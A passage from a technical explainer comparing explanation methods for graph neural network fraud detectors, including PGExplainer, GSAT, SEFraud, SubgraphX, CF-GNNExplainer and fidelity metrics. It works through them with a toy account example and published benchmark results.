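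For a new alert, PGExplainer runs the GNN and the small network once each, then ranks the edges by score. Because the scores depend only on embeddings, senders with identical embeddings get identical scores. In the version of T's graph with four equally risky senders, all four would tie, whereas GNNExplainer would favour some over others because of its random start. The drawback is that payments of £10 and £10,000 from the same sender to T would also get the same score, even if the GNN takes the amounts into account.

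PGExplainer also doesn't identify which node features matter, a task Luo and colleagues leave to existing feature-selection methods. Because it scores edges separately, its explanation can be disconnected, and could, for example, omit a transfer from the middle of a trail. Mills, Qharabagh and colleagues (2025) note this problem in *Applying Graph Explanation to Operator Fusion*, which uses graph explainers to speed up neural networks on chips. Luo and colleagues propose two optional penalties, one that encourages the explanation to include neighbouring edges together and another that applies only when the explanation exceeds a set size, but they used neither in their main experiments.

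### Reported results and a retest

Luo and colleagues report that PGExplainer was up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. Timings in *SEFraud* range from 12 times faster on BA-2Motifs, a set of artificial graphs that each contain either a house-shaped pattern or a five-node ring, to 108 times faster on Tree-Cycles.

These comparisons leave out the time to train PGExplainer. Luo and colleagues defend this by showing that PGExplainer performs fairly well after training on only a few instances (they tried between one and 30). Training on 30 instances for 30 rounds, with one sampled graph per instance, would take 900 runs of the GNN. That is about as many as GNNExplainer needs for nine explanations of 100 steps each, so a fraud team would make up the training time in its first morning of use.

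The accuracy claims have held up less well. Luo and colleagues (2020) report an AUC gain of up to 24.7 per cent over GNNExplainer, measured against known answers. Miao, Liu and Li (2022) retested both methods in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. They trained a new GNN for each of ten runs, whereas Luo and colleagues' figures came from a selected GNN.

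| Dataset | Explainer | AUC, 2020 | AUC, 2022 retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | GNNExplainer | 0.742 | 0.674 ± 0.033 |
| BA-2Motifs | PGExplainer | 0.926 | 0.846 ± 0.091 |
| Mutag | GNNExplainer | 0.727 | 0.620 ± 0.055 |
| Mutag | PGExplainer | 0.873 | 0.609 ± 0.171 |

On Mutag, PGExplainer's advantage disappeared and its results varied widely from run to run. The retest also used a different type of GNN, which may account for part of the drop. Either way, a team cannot assume that the 2020 figures apply to its own model.

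Miao and colleagues also found that longer training made the explanations worse. On Mutag, PGExplainer picked out the right chemical groups in the first five to ten rounds, while its loss was still high. Further training lowered the loss but moved the explanations away from those groups. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the explainer finds edges that happen to separate the training examples. But the GNNs were only about 90 per cent accurate on Mutag, so some of the later explanations may have reflected features the models really used. A fraud team has no known correct explanations to help it settle this question or decide when to stop training.

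### GSAT: learning the prediction and the explanation together

Miao and colleagues argue that any explainer for an already trained GNN is at a disadvantage, because the GNN learned from whole graphs and may respond poorly to subgraphs. Their method, GSAT, trains the explainer and the classifier together. Both use the same GNN, except for their last layers. The explainer gives each edge a probability p, GSAT randomly keeps the edge with that probability, and the classifier predicts from the edges that remain.

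Training minimises

−E[ log P(Y | G_S) ] + β · Σ [ p log(p / r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − r)) ],

where E is the average over the random draws, G_S is the randomly thinned graph, Y is the true label and the sum runs over the edges. The number r is a default keeping probability, usually 0.7, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards correct predictions from the thinned graph. The second is zero when an edge's probability equals r and grows as the probability moves away in either direction. At r = 0.7, always keeping an edge costs 0.357β and always dropping it costs 1.204β. The model therefore pays for certainty about an edge, and does so only where certainty improves the prediction enough. The penalty limits how much information about the input graph reaches the classifier.

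Suppose T's model stayed fixed, β were 0.5, and training adjusted only the edge probabilities for T. The best values would be about 0.93 for A and B and 0.76 for C. C's probability stays near the default because C contributes little. An analyst needs to look at the ranking and the distance from r, because even a completely irrelevant payment would get 0.7. Reading C's 0.76 as "fairly important" would therefore be a mistake.

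GSAT doesn't limit the size of the explanation subgraph, since relevant subgraphs can be large, small or in several pieces. Its explanation AUC was 0.987 on BA-2Motifs and 0.996 on Mutag, with little variation between runs. Prediction accuracy hardly changed on ordinary data. On graphs made from images of handwritten digits, for example, it was 96.2 per cent with GSAT and 95.7 per cent without.

The results were more mixed on Spurious-Motif, an artificial dataset that contains a misleading clue. A small pattern determines each graph's label, but the rest of the graph also tends to match the label in training and does not in testing. With a match in 70 per cent of training graphs, GSAT raised accuracy from 39.0 to 49.1 per cent. Its explanation AUC was 0.741, barely above PGExplainer's 0.723. The AUC fell to 0.659 without the penalty, and to 0.558 with fixed edge weights in place of random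 draws, so it depends heavily on the randomness.

GSAT can also start from an existing GNN and fine-tune it. On the same data, this raised the explanation AUC to 0.856 but lowered accuracy to 41.3 per cent. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the explanations describe the new GNN, not the one that produced earlier alerts.

Miao and colleagues prove that the ideal version of their objective recovers the right subgraph if, apart from random noise, the label is an invertible function of the subgraph, meaning that someone could reconstruct the subgraph from the label. Fraud labels do not meet this condition, because thousands of different payment patterns share the label "fraud". The paper's experiments also concern whole-graph labels, whereas an account alert is a prediction about one node.

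### SEFraud at a Chinese bank

Li and colleagues, from Huawei, Peking University and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), built a fraud detector called SEFraud that masks both edges and node features. A graph transformer first processes the graph, which can contain several types of node and relation. One small network then computes a mask for each node's features from the raw features, the transformer's output and the node's type. A second network computes a mask for each edge from the transformer's output for the two nodes it connects and the relation's type. The detector makes its prediction from the graph reweighted by these masks.

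Training combines an ordinary prediction loss with a "triplet" loss:

max(0, d(y, p⁺) − d(y, p⁻) + α),

where y is the true label, d is the cross-entropy, p⁺ is the prediction with the learned masks and p⁻ is the prediction after all mask values have changed sign. The loss is zero once the normal masks beat the reversed ones by a margin α. Li and colleagues intend this to push important inputs towards high mask values. But the detector trains at the same time, so it could also learn to respond badly to any reversed input, whether or not the masks rank the inputs correctly.

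On a public dataset of Yelp reviews, SEFraud detected spam with an AUC of 0.868. The best competitor, xFraud, which pairs a GNN with GNNExplainer, reached 0.799. Removing the triplet loss cut SEFraud's AUC to 0.835. In tests with a simpler GNN on four artificial datasets with known answers, SEFraud's masks scored higher than PGExplainer's published results on three and lower on Tree-Cycles, 0.965 to 0.987.

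ICBC then deployed the system. Each month's data had about 86,000 nodes and 18,000 edges, and the researchers trained the model on one month and tested it on the next. They report an average AUC of 97 per cent, a recall (the share of fraud cases caught) of 0.98, and 0.4 milliseconds to predict and explain one case. SEFraud scored even higher on a separate ICBC benchmark in the paper, which contains simulated data based on the bank's statistics.

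In the deployment, at least 50,000 of the 86,000 nodes had no edges, since 18,000 edges can touch at most 36,000 nodes. Any explanation for those nodes had to come from features such as an overdue balance or a credit score, so PGExplainer, which selects only edges, would have returned nothing for them.

Bank experts reviewed 100 cases that SEFraud had labelled as fraud and judged the explanations logical and consistent with their experience. In one case, the explanation combined an equity link to a known fraudster with a low behavioural score and a large overdue balance. The review shows that the explanations are plausible, but it did not compare them with those from another explainer. Li and colleagues also did not measure how removing the highlighted inputs changed the prediction, or report what the explanations looked like for honest customers whom the system had wrongly flagged.

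### Are built-in explanations faithful by construction?

The argument for built-in explanations is that if a classifier receives only the explanation subgraph, nothing outside that subgraph can have affected its output. Li and colleagues make the related argument that high prediction accuracy shows the masks are valid.

The first difficulty is that many of these models never fully separate the inputs they use from those they discard. In GSAT's training, an edge with a keeping probability of 0.7 reaches the classifier seven times out of ten. In SEFraud, inputs with low mask values still affect the prediction, but less. The short list that an analyst reads therefore omits some of what the classifier received.

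Even when the classifier receives only the selected subgraph, the explanation can mislead, because the part that selects the subgraph has already processed the whole graph. Suppose this selector learned to pass on only the payment from C when the payments from A and B were also present, and nothing otherwise. The classifier could then learn to flag any account for which it receives C's payment. It would flag T correctly, and the explanation would be C's payment alone, yet removing the payment from A or B would clear the flag. The explanation would be true of the classifier but not of the whole system, and the prediction loss alone does not prevent this.

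A third objection is that training can favour explanations that do not reveal the model's rule. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* analyses GSAT and several similar models, assuming perfect accuracy and a clean split between the explanation and the rest of the graph. It proves that their objectives favour the smallest subgraph that keeps the label, which it calls a "trivial explanation". Models that follow different rules can have identical trivial explanations. For example, one model might flag an account that has received at least one risky payment, while another might flag an account only if every payment it has received is risky. If an account has received only risky payments, the smallest explanation under either rule is a single risky payment. An analyst could not tell from it that one ordinary salary payment would clear the account under the second rule.

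A trivial explanation can also keep the label only because it leaves out evidence against it. In the version of T's graph that includes the salary, A and B alone give p = 0.731, which keeps the flag. Adding the salary lowers p to exactly 0.5, which clears the flag, so the flag on the full graph also depends on C. The paper contrasts trivial explanations with prime implicants, the smallest sets that keep the label however much of the remaining graph is present. Here the only prime implicant is the set of A, B and C. For labels that depend only on whether some pattern exists, such as a ring of transfers, the paper proves that every trivial explanation of a positive case is a prime implicant. Built-in explanations are more reliable for such labels, but in many fraud models, evidence in the customer's favour also affects the prediction.

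Repeated evidence also makes brevity conflict with faithfulness, and training favours brevity. An explanation scores above zero on necessity only if it overlaps with every prime implicant. In the graph with four equally risky senders and no salary, every pair of senders is a prime implicant, so an explanation must name at least three of them.

As a remedy, the paper adds a second, transparent model that works on node features and leaves patterns in the graph to the GNN. Across three artificial and five real datasets, the combination predicted at least as well as standard self-explaining GNNs. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues had earlier applied different measures of faithfulness to several such models in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), and found limitations in both the models and the measures. A 2026 survey, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, still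 describes telling faithful explanations from merely plausible ones as an unsolved problem. Built-in explanations therefore need the tests that Jacovi and Goldberg call for.

### Choosing an approach

For a few hundred alerts a day, speed alone is a poor reason to switch from GNNExplainer. A single-pass method becomes worthwhile when every transaction needs an explanation, or when the explanation must appear with the alert. At 0.4 milliseconds per case, SEFraud would take about 34 seconds to explain 86,000 accounts.

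Many banks cannot freely replace a model that a vendor supplied or that their risk department has approved. PGExplainer suits them better than a self-explaining model because it doesn't change the GNN, but they need access to the GNN's embeddings and gradients as well as its scores. A team building a new detector has more reason to try a self-explaining model. It should compare that model's accuracy with a plain GNN's on its own data, since published results differ on which is more accurate.

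PGExplainer learns from past cases, so it may explain a new kind of fraud badly even when the GNN flags it correctly. GNNExplainer avoids this problem because it optimises a new explanation for each case. The bank also has to retrain PGExplainer every time it updates the GNN, because retraining the GNN can completely change the embeddings that PGExplainer's scoring network was trained on, even when the predictions barely change.

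Retraining a self-explaining model updates both its predictions and its explanations, but both can go out of date between updates. The ICBC test extended only one month ahead. A team that uses PGExplainer or a self-explaining model can check for this by running GNNExplainer on a small sample of alerts each week and comparing how well each method's subgraphs preserve the current model's predictions. If the faster method starts to do worse than GNNExplainer, it needs retraining.

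## Searching for important subgraphs and for changes that reverse a prediction

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score each edge separately, so the edges in an explanation may not connect to each other, and the scores can understate how much a group of payments matters together. SubgraphX scores whole connected subgraphs instead. CF-GNNExplainer looks for the fewest edges whose deletion reverses the prediction.

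### How SubgraphX searches

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which starts with the whole computation graph and removes one node at a time, along with its edges. If a removal splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece. It stops when the subgraph is small enough to serve as an explanation.

The possible sequences of removals form a tree with far too many branches to try, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from programs that play Go. At each step it chooses the removal with the highest value of

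Q + λ · R · √N / (1 + n).

R is the score of the subgraph that the removal would leave, and Q is the average final score of earlier attempts that made the same removal. n is the number of times the search has tried this removal, and N is the total number of times it has tried any removal from this point. The second term shrinks as n grows, so early attempts spread out over different removals and later ones return to those that scored well. λ, which Yuan and colleagues set to 5 or 10, controls the balance between the two. After 20 attempts, SubgraphX returns the best final subgraph it has found.

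To save time, the search considers only 12 removals at each step, chosen by how many links the nodes have. On 50 molecules, it took 107 seconds per molecule when it considered the least-connected nodes first and 22 seconds when it considered the most-connected first. The faster order gave somewhat worse explanations. It might also work poorly for fraud, because it considers removing the most-connected accounts first, and one of those may be the account that collects the stolen money.

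### Shapley values

SubgraphX scores a subgraph by its Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. The candidate subgraph G_i counts as one player and every node outside it as another. The value is

φ(G_i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {G_i}) − f(S) ],

where P is the set of players, S runs over all groups of players that leave out G_i, and f is the predicted probability when only the listed players are present. If the players joined in random order, the first bracket would be the chance that exactly the players in S joined before G_i. The Shapley value is therefore the average rise in the prediction when G_i joins.

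The rule is easiest to follow with T's three payments as the players. How much the payment from A contributes depends on which payments are already included.

| Already present | Weight | Rise in p when A joins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0.222 |
| B | 1/6 | 0.462 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.302 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0.440 |

The weighted average is 0.348. B has the same value, and C's is 0.075. Before rounding, the three values add up to 0.770, the gap between p with all the payments and p with none. Shapley values always add up to this gap.

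This calculation illustrates only the scoring rule, because SubgraphX scores connected subgraphs. SubgraphX would treat A and B, joined through T, as a single player. Together they raise p by 0.684 without C and by 0.742 with C, so their score is the average, 0.713. A and C together score 0.439. If the explanation may include two senders, SubgraphX should therefore return A and B. All three senders together score higher, at 0.770, so the method needs a size limit, as GNNExplainer does.

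Shapley values deal well with repeated evidence. With the extra senders D and E, p is 0.996, and removing any one of the four risky payments lowers it only to 0.971, so single deletions make each payment look unimportant. The four share the credit equally, with Shapley values of 0.225 each, against 0.049 for C. Shapley values can also be negative. If T received a salary with a risk value of −1 in addition to the original three payments, the salary's Shapley value would be −0.137, meaning that it counts in T's favour. SubgraphX itself returns only the best subgraph it finds, so an analyst would see the salary, or all four risky senders, only if the software also displayed individual values.

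### Sampling and cost

In a molecule with 25 atoms, scoring a single atom exactly could mean running the model on nearly 17 million groups of other atoms, with and without the atom in question. SubgraphX reduces the work in two ways. It counts as players only the nodes within L steps of the subgraph, where L is the number of GNN layers, and it averages over 100 sampled groups instead of all of them:

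φ(G_i) ≈ (1/100) · Σ_t [ f(S_t ∪ {G_i}) − f(S_t) ].

For T, an estimate of A's value from 100 random orders would usually be within about 0.02 of the exact value. That is easily accurate enough to separate A from C, but chance would decide whether A or B ranked first.

SubgraphX simulates a node's absence by setting its features to zero and leaving its edges in place, because GNNs can be very sensitive to changes in structure. For T, this has the same effect as deleting the payment. In a model with several layers, however, an account with zeroed features still passes on messages from its neighbors. SubgraphX may therefore underrate an account that matters mainly because it links others, such as a mule account in the middle of a laundering chain.

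Yuan and colleagues timed the methods on the same 50 molecules, which had 25 atoms on average. SubgraphX took 77.8 seconds per molecule, GNNExplainer 16.2 seconds, and PGExplainer 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training. Exact Shapley values took more than ten hours. At 77.8 seconds each, SubgraphX would need almost 11 hours to explain 500 alerts on one machine. They report that their approximation is 11 times faster than sampling from the whole graph, but they used 1,000 samples for the slower version and 100 for SubgraphX, so most of the speedup probably comes from using fewer samples.

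Removing SubgraphX's explanations lowered the predicted probability by 0.55 on average, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. This test somewhat favours SubgraphX, because one term in its Shapley value is the fall in probability when a subgraph is removed from the full graph, whereas the other two methods look for edges that preserve the prediction. Even so, a threefold difference is large, and SubgraphX also did better in five of six comparisons across datasets and types of GNN.

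### CF-GNNExplainer

The explainer that Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021) present in *CF-GNNExplainer* learns which edges to delete by minimising

1[same label] · log P(y | G′) + β · d,

where y is the original label, G′ is the graph after the deletions, and d is the number of deleted edges. The factor 1[same label] equals 1 while the model still predicts y and 0 once the prediction changes. The first term therefore pushes the probability of the original label down until the prediction changes, then switches off. The second term, whose strength is β, keeps the number of deletions small.

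The method gives each edge an adjustable number that starts at 1. It applies a sigmoid to this number and keeps the edge if the result is at least 0.5, so at the start it keeps every edge. It always checks for a changed prediction on a graph in which each edge is either kept or removed, so any answer it returns reverses the model's output.

CF-GNNExplainer runs for a fixed number of steps, 500 in the main experiments, and keeps a record of the smallest set of deletions that changed the prediction. It needs this record because the loss moves the search towards a change of label but would not select a counterfactual by itself. With the published β of 0.5, T's untouched graph has a loss of −0.201, while the graph without A's payment has a higher loss of 0.5, even though only the second graph removes T's flag.

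Lucic and colleagues tested the method on three of the artificial datasets from the GNNExplainer paper. They counted an explanation as accurate if it deleted only edges inside the planted pattern.

| Dataset | Predictions reversed | Average deletions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 79% | 2.09 | 0.94 |
| Tree-Grid | 93% | 1.47 | 0.96 |
| BA-Shapes | 61% | 2.39 | 0.96 |

BA-Shapes has much larger computation graphs, with about 1,100 edges on average, and the method found no counterfactual for 39 per cent of its nodes. Counterfactuals did exist, because randomly deleting edges reversed every prediction, though it took about 500 deletions on average. A fraud team should therefore treat "no counterfactual found" as a failed search rather than as evidence that a flag is secure.

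### When several answers are equally small

Deleting either A's payment or B's would reverse the prediction for T, but CF-GNNExplainer would find neither counterfactual. The numbers for A and B start out equal and receive identical updates, so the method deletes and restores the two payments together and never tries deleting just one. At best it could return the pair, which is twice as large as necessary. If the two risk values differed clearly, the method could delete one payment first and find a single-payment counterfactual. An analyst would still see only one of the two counterfactuals, because when the method finds a second answer of the same size as the first, it keeps only the later one.

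Such ties are common for factual explanations too. *Zorro* (2021), which presents an explainer that selects nodes and features, looked for explanations of the same prediction that shared no selected elements. About half of the 300 nodes it examined had between two and ten such explanations. Allowing overlap would probably give many more.

Showing an analyst only A could lead to a poor decision. If A is T's employer, the analyst has good reason to doubt the flag. But if A is suspicious, the analyst may block T without looking at B, even though the flag also depended on B's payment. A better message would be: "The flag depends on both A's and B's payments. If either were missing, the model would not flag this account."

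Listing every answer works only when there are few. With D and E added, clearing the flag requires removing any three of the four risky payments, so there are four overlapping answers. An analyst would understand this faster from one sentence saying that the flag stays as long as at least two of the four payments remain.

For accounts with small computation graphs, software can find all the tied answers by brute force. If the graph has 30 edges, testing every deletion of one or two edges takes 465 runs of the model, fewer than CF-GNNExplainer's 500 steps. This also guarantees the smallest answer if one or two deletions are enough to reverse the prediction. For larger graphs, a team could rerun the search without letting it delete the edges it has already found, to see whether the flag also depends on others.

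### Combining the two goals

The method of Tan and colleagues, called CF², puts sufficiency and necessity into one loss. It minimises

size + λ · [ α · L_f + (1 − α) · L_c ].

L_f is zero if the model, given only the explanation, scores the original label at least 0.5 above the next most likely one. L_c is zero if the model, with the explanation removed, scores that other label at least 0.5 above the original. Each loss grows as its margin shrinks below 0.5 or reverses. Tan and colleagues set α to 0.6, which slightly favours sufficiency, and found that results changed little as long as α was not 0 or 1.

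The weight λ matters more for T. When we compare whole subsets, A and B give the lowest total if λ is between about 1.6 and 44. Above that, all three payments give the lowest total, because A and B alone give the flag a margin of 0.462, just short of 0.5, and C makes up the difference. Tan and colleagues used values from 20 to 1,000, depending on the dataset. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) used 500 and 1,000 when it compared CF² with another combined method. A fraud team that copied the larger of these values could get explanations that include payments like C.

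Tan and colleagues also measured how often each method's explanations passed the two tests. The molecules below come from a selected set in which the nitrobenzene structure fully determines the label.

| Method | Necessary | Sufficient | Average edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 72% | 97% | 15.0 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96% | 7% | 7.7 |
| CF² | 97% | 100% | 15.0 |

As expected, CF² does best on the two properties it was built to optimise. CF-GNNExplainer's deletions nearly always changed the prediction, but the deleted edges alone rarely supported the original prediction. An analyst who read them as the full evidence for a flag would usually miss part of it. The gap was much smaller on CiteSeer, a citation network, where 70 per cent of CF-GNNExplainer's explanations were necessary and 82 per cent were sufficient.

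In *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) list all connected subgraphs of up to five nodes and rank them on each of the two goals separately, instead of weighting the goals. Their method, GNN-MOExp, returns the subgraph with the best combined rank. It took no more than three seconds per node on two citation networks and needs only the model's outputs. However, it excludes subgraphs that contain loops, to avoid circular reasoning such as classing two researchers by each other's field. This would also exclude a loop of transfers, which may be what a money-laundering investigator needs to see.

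### Changes that could not happen

Deleting a payment from the graph shows what the model depends on. It isn't advice to the customer, since nobody can delete a payment that has already been made, and it doesn't predict how an investigation will change the score. Lucic and colleagues describe the changes their method suggests as candidates, because what someone can do depends on the situation.

An investigation is more likely to change what the bank knows about a sender. If new evidence lowered A's risk value from 2 to 1, p would fall to 0.622 and the flag would remain, although deleting A's payment clears it. Explainers that can change features as well as edges fit this case better. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) introduces one, XPlore, which uses the model's gradients to find small combinations of feature changes, added edges and deleted edges.

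Added edges can point to missing data. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* gives the example of a model that predicts drugs A and B are safe together. If adding an interaction between A and a third drug, C, would change the prediction, a doctor whose patient already takes C has a reason to investigate, because records of drug interactions are incomplete. Similarly, adding two salary payments with risk values of −1 each would lower T's p to 0.378, so an analyst could check whether T's owner has a salary paid into another bank.

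Allowing additions makes the search much larger. In a network of 100 accounts with 300 one-way links, a method could add any of 9,600 other links, most of them meaningless. The comparative study includes a baseline that tries every combination of up to two additions and two deletions, and notes that the results are often implausible. *ATEX-CF* (2026) guides its choice of additions and deletions with techniques from adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to fool a model. Such changes may easily affect the model's output but be impossible in practice, such as a payment dated before the account opened. C2Explainer, another method in the comparative study, adds only links from a list fixed in advance. A bank could fill that list with links its staff can verify. It should also keep the results internal, since a list of small changes that clear a flag would help fraudsters avoid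 detection.

### Letting the user set the search

Explanations are often large and hard for experts to query, according to *Graph Data Management and Graph Machine Learning* (2025). *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (Sun, Valente and colleagues, 2021) describes an early response, an interactive tool called GNNViz. Users can look for changes to the graph that preserve, correct or reverse a prediction. More recent systems also let users choose the measures or the shape of the answer.

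*Interpreting Graph Inference with Skyline Explanations* (Qiu, Che and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that returns up to k subgraphs, compared on several measures the user picks. The method drops a subgraph if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. For T, four subgraphs remain when the measures are size and the two effects on p.

| Payments | Number | Fall in p if removed | Fall in p if only these are kept |
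|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.440 | 0.549 |
| B | 1 | 0.440 | 0.549 |
| A and B | 2 | 0.742 | 0.087 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 0.770 | 0.000 |

A and C together drop out because A and B are better on both effects and no larger. If k is at least four, the tie between A and B stays visible, so the second counterfactual is no longer hidden. Qiu and colleagues illustrate the method with a Bitcoin address that a GNN labelled illicit. One subgraph matched a "peel chain", in which small amounts split off from a large sum at each step. Another matched a "spindle", which sends money along long paths through shadow addresses, and a third combined the two. This one example doesn't establish how often the alternatives correspond to real laundering schemes.

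*Declarative Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents SliceGXQ, a system that accepts written queries. A user can specify the account, the GNN layer to examine, the explanation's maximum size and a pattern it must contain, such as a link between two fraud nodes. The system checks each candidate explanation and returns only those that preserve the prediction or, for a counterfactual, reverse it. In a demonstration on Yelp reviews, a neighbouring node appeared as benign in the explanations for the first two layers and as fraud in the third, so the user examined the third layer first. Yu and colleagues did not test the system with users or measure how many candidates fail the check.

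Queries make it easy for an analyst to confirm a suspicion. In the graph with D and E, if an analyst who suspects D asks for a pair of payments that includes D, the system will return one that passes the check. The system could guard against this by also reporting the best explanation without D.

### Comparing the four methods

Of the four main methods, only SubgraphX works with just a model's inputs and outputs. It therefore suits a bank whose vendor provides scores but not gradients, as long as the bank can submit altered graphs for scoring. Yuan and colleagues measured the times below on small molecules. They did not time CF-GNNExplainer, so its entry gives the number of optimisation steps instead.

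| Method | Question answered | Cost per case | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Which edges and features keep the prediction in place? | 16.2 seconds | The answer changes with the penalties and the random start |
| PGExplainer | Which edges keep the prediction, judging by patterns learned from other cases? | 0.02 seconds, after 362 seconds of training | Poor explanations for new kinds of fraud or after the GNN changes |
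| SubgraphX | Which connected group of nodes adds most to the prediction on average? | 77.8 seconds | Shows one group when others are equally good |
| CF-GNNExplainer | Which few edges would reverse the prediction if deleted? | 500 steps, against 100 to 300 for GNNExplainer | Finds no answer in dense graphs, or gives only part of the evidence |

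## Checking that an explanation reflects the model

Different explainers can return different subgraphs for the same alert, so a fraud team needs a way to tell which one reflects the model. Fidelity scores measure how necessary a subgraph is by how far the predicted probability falls when it is removed, and how sufficient it is by how little the probability falls when only the subgraph is kept.

### Fidelity, sparsity and a combined score

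Three measures describe the result:

fidelity+ = p(G) − p(G without S)

fidelity− = p(G) − p(S alone)

sparsity = 1 − |S| / |G|

G is the computation graph, S is the explanation subgraph, and bars around a graph denote its number of edges. The function p gives the probability of the class the model predicted for the full graph. A good explanation has high fidelity+ and low fidelity−. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) collected the field's datasets, algorithms and measures into a shared testbed, and later papers often cite this survey for the two fidelity measures.

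GraphFramEx, a 2022 benchmark by Amara, Ying and colleagues, combines the two in a characterisation score. With equal weights, this is the harmonic mean of fidelity+ and 1 − fidelity−:

2 · fidelity+ · (1 − fidelity−) / (fidelity+ + 1 − fidelity−).

A harmonic mean is high only when both of its parts are high. For account T, the measures come out as follows.

| Explanation | Sparsity | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Characterisation score |
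|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.67 | 0.087 | 0.742 | 0.13 |
| A | 0.67 | 0.440 | 0.549 | 0.45 |
| A and B | 0.33 | 0.742 | 0.087 | 0.82 |
| A, B and C | 0.00 | 0.770 | 0.000 | 0.87 |

A and B together score much better than A alone, as they should. But the full set of payments scores better still, because neither fidelity takes size into account, and nor does the characterisation score, which is calculated from them. Scores are therefore comparable only between explanations of the same size. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) follows this rule by comparing methods at matched sparsity. It first converts edge explanations into node explanations, because some methods select edges and others select nodes, and five nodes can have anywhere from a few to twenty edges between them.

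A sound explanation can have a low fidelity+ when the evidence is redundant. With the extra senders D and E, A and B are still enough to trigger the flag, but their fidelity+ drops to 0.178 because D and E keep the probability high when A and B are removed. Every pair of risky senders has the same score, while an explanation that includes all four scores 0.920. A low fidelity+ can therefore mean that the explanation is too small to cover all the evidence, rather than that it includes the wrong payments.

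Evidence in the customer's favour causes a different error. In the version of T's graph that includes the salary, p is 0.622 on the full graph and 0.731 with A and B alone, so the fidelity− of A and B is −0.109. If lower is better, this beats the score of 0 for matching the model's original output exactly, but only because the explanation omits the salary. A team should treat a clearly negative fidelity− as a sign of missing evidence, not as an excellent score.

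### When removing edges makes a strange graph

T's model is a short formula that gives a sensible answer for any set of payments. A real GNN learns from examples, and its output may mean little for an input unlike the graphs it was trained on, called an out-of-distribution input. Suppose a bank trained its model on accounts with dozens of payments each. An account stripped down to two payments would be unlike any of them, so if the fraud probability falls, the cause may be the graph's unusual shape rather than the lost evidence.

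Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) make this objection in detail in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*. One of their examples is a classifier that outputs "yes" only if a graph contains a certain ring and has a normal number of edges. The ring is the right explanation, but on its own it has too few edges, so the classifier outputs "no". The right explanation therefore scores as badly on fidelity− as an empty one. They also reduced graphs from BA-2Motifs to two numbers each and plotted them, and the whole graphs, the explanation subgraphs and the parts left over formed visibly separate groups.

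The analyst wants to know which payments counted as evidence on an account like T. Fidelity accurately measures how the model responds when 95 per cent of the payments are deleted, but the bank will never have to score an account in that state.

Zheng and colleagues address this by making much smaller changes to the graph. Robust fidelity+ removes each edge of the explanation with a probability of 0.1. Robust fidelity− keeps the whole explanation and each of the other edges with a probability of 0.9. In both cases, the model still receives a nearly complete graph. Both measures average the fall in predicted probability over 50 random draws. The exact averages for T follow.

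| Explanation | Robust fidelity+ | Robust fidelity− |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.009 | 0.087 |
| A | 0.044 | 0.053 |
| A and B | 0.087 | 0.009 |
| A, B and C | 0.096 | 0.000 |

To test the remedy, Zheng and colleagues gradually corrupted the known answers for a set of graphs by dropping some correct edges and adding some wrong ones. They then measured the rank correlation between each score and the number of errors. A good fidelity+ should fall steadily as errors increase, giving a correlation of −1. They tested two types of GNN. A graph convolutional network (GCN) scales each message by how many links its two nodes have, and a graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds the messages up.

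| Dataset | GCN, original | GCN, robust | GIN, original | GIN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| Mutag | −0.190 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

The original fidelity+ was close to useless in four of the eight cases, while the robust version was nearly perfect in seven. In the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid, both versions ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on this kind of task, yet its test accuracy there was 97 per cent, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

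Robust fidelity has other problems. It still favours large explanations, as the last row for T shows, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fix this. It is also sensitive to the removal rate. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for robust fidelity+ had the wrong sign once the rate exceeded 0.2. Zheng and colleagues could see this because they had known answers to compare with, but a bank has none. The estimate is also noisy for small explanations. Only about five of 50 draws would remove A's payment, so the score for A alone would typically be off by about 0.02, almost half its true value of 0.044. For an explanation of a few edges, computing the average exactly is better. The robust scores also took 4 to 17 times as long to compute as the original ones.

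The validation also assumes that the model relies on the chemically correct edges. In one molecule, the chemically correct explanation had a fidelity+ of 0.619 and a fidelity− of 0.627, while a deliberately wrong one did better on both, with 0.697 and −0.030. Zheng and colleagues present this as a failure of fidelity. But their two GNNs were only 81 and 82 per cent accurate on these molecules, so the model may have used the "wrong" edges, as with PGExplainer's later explanations on Mutag.

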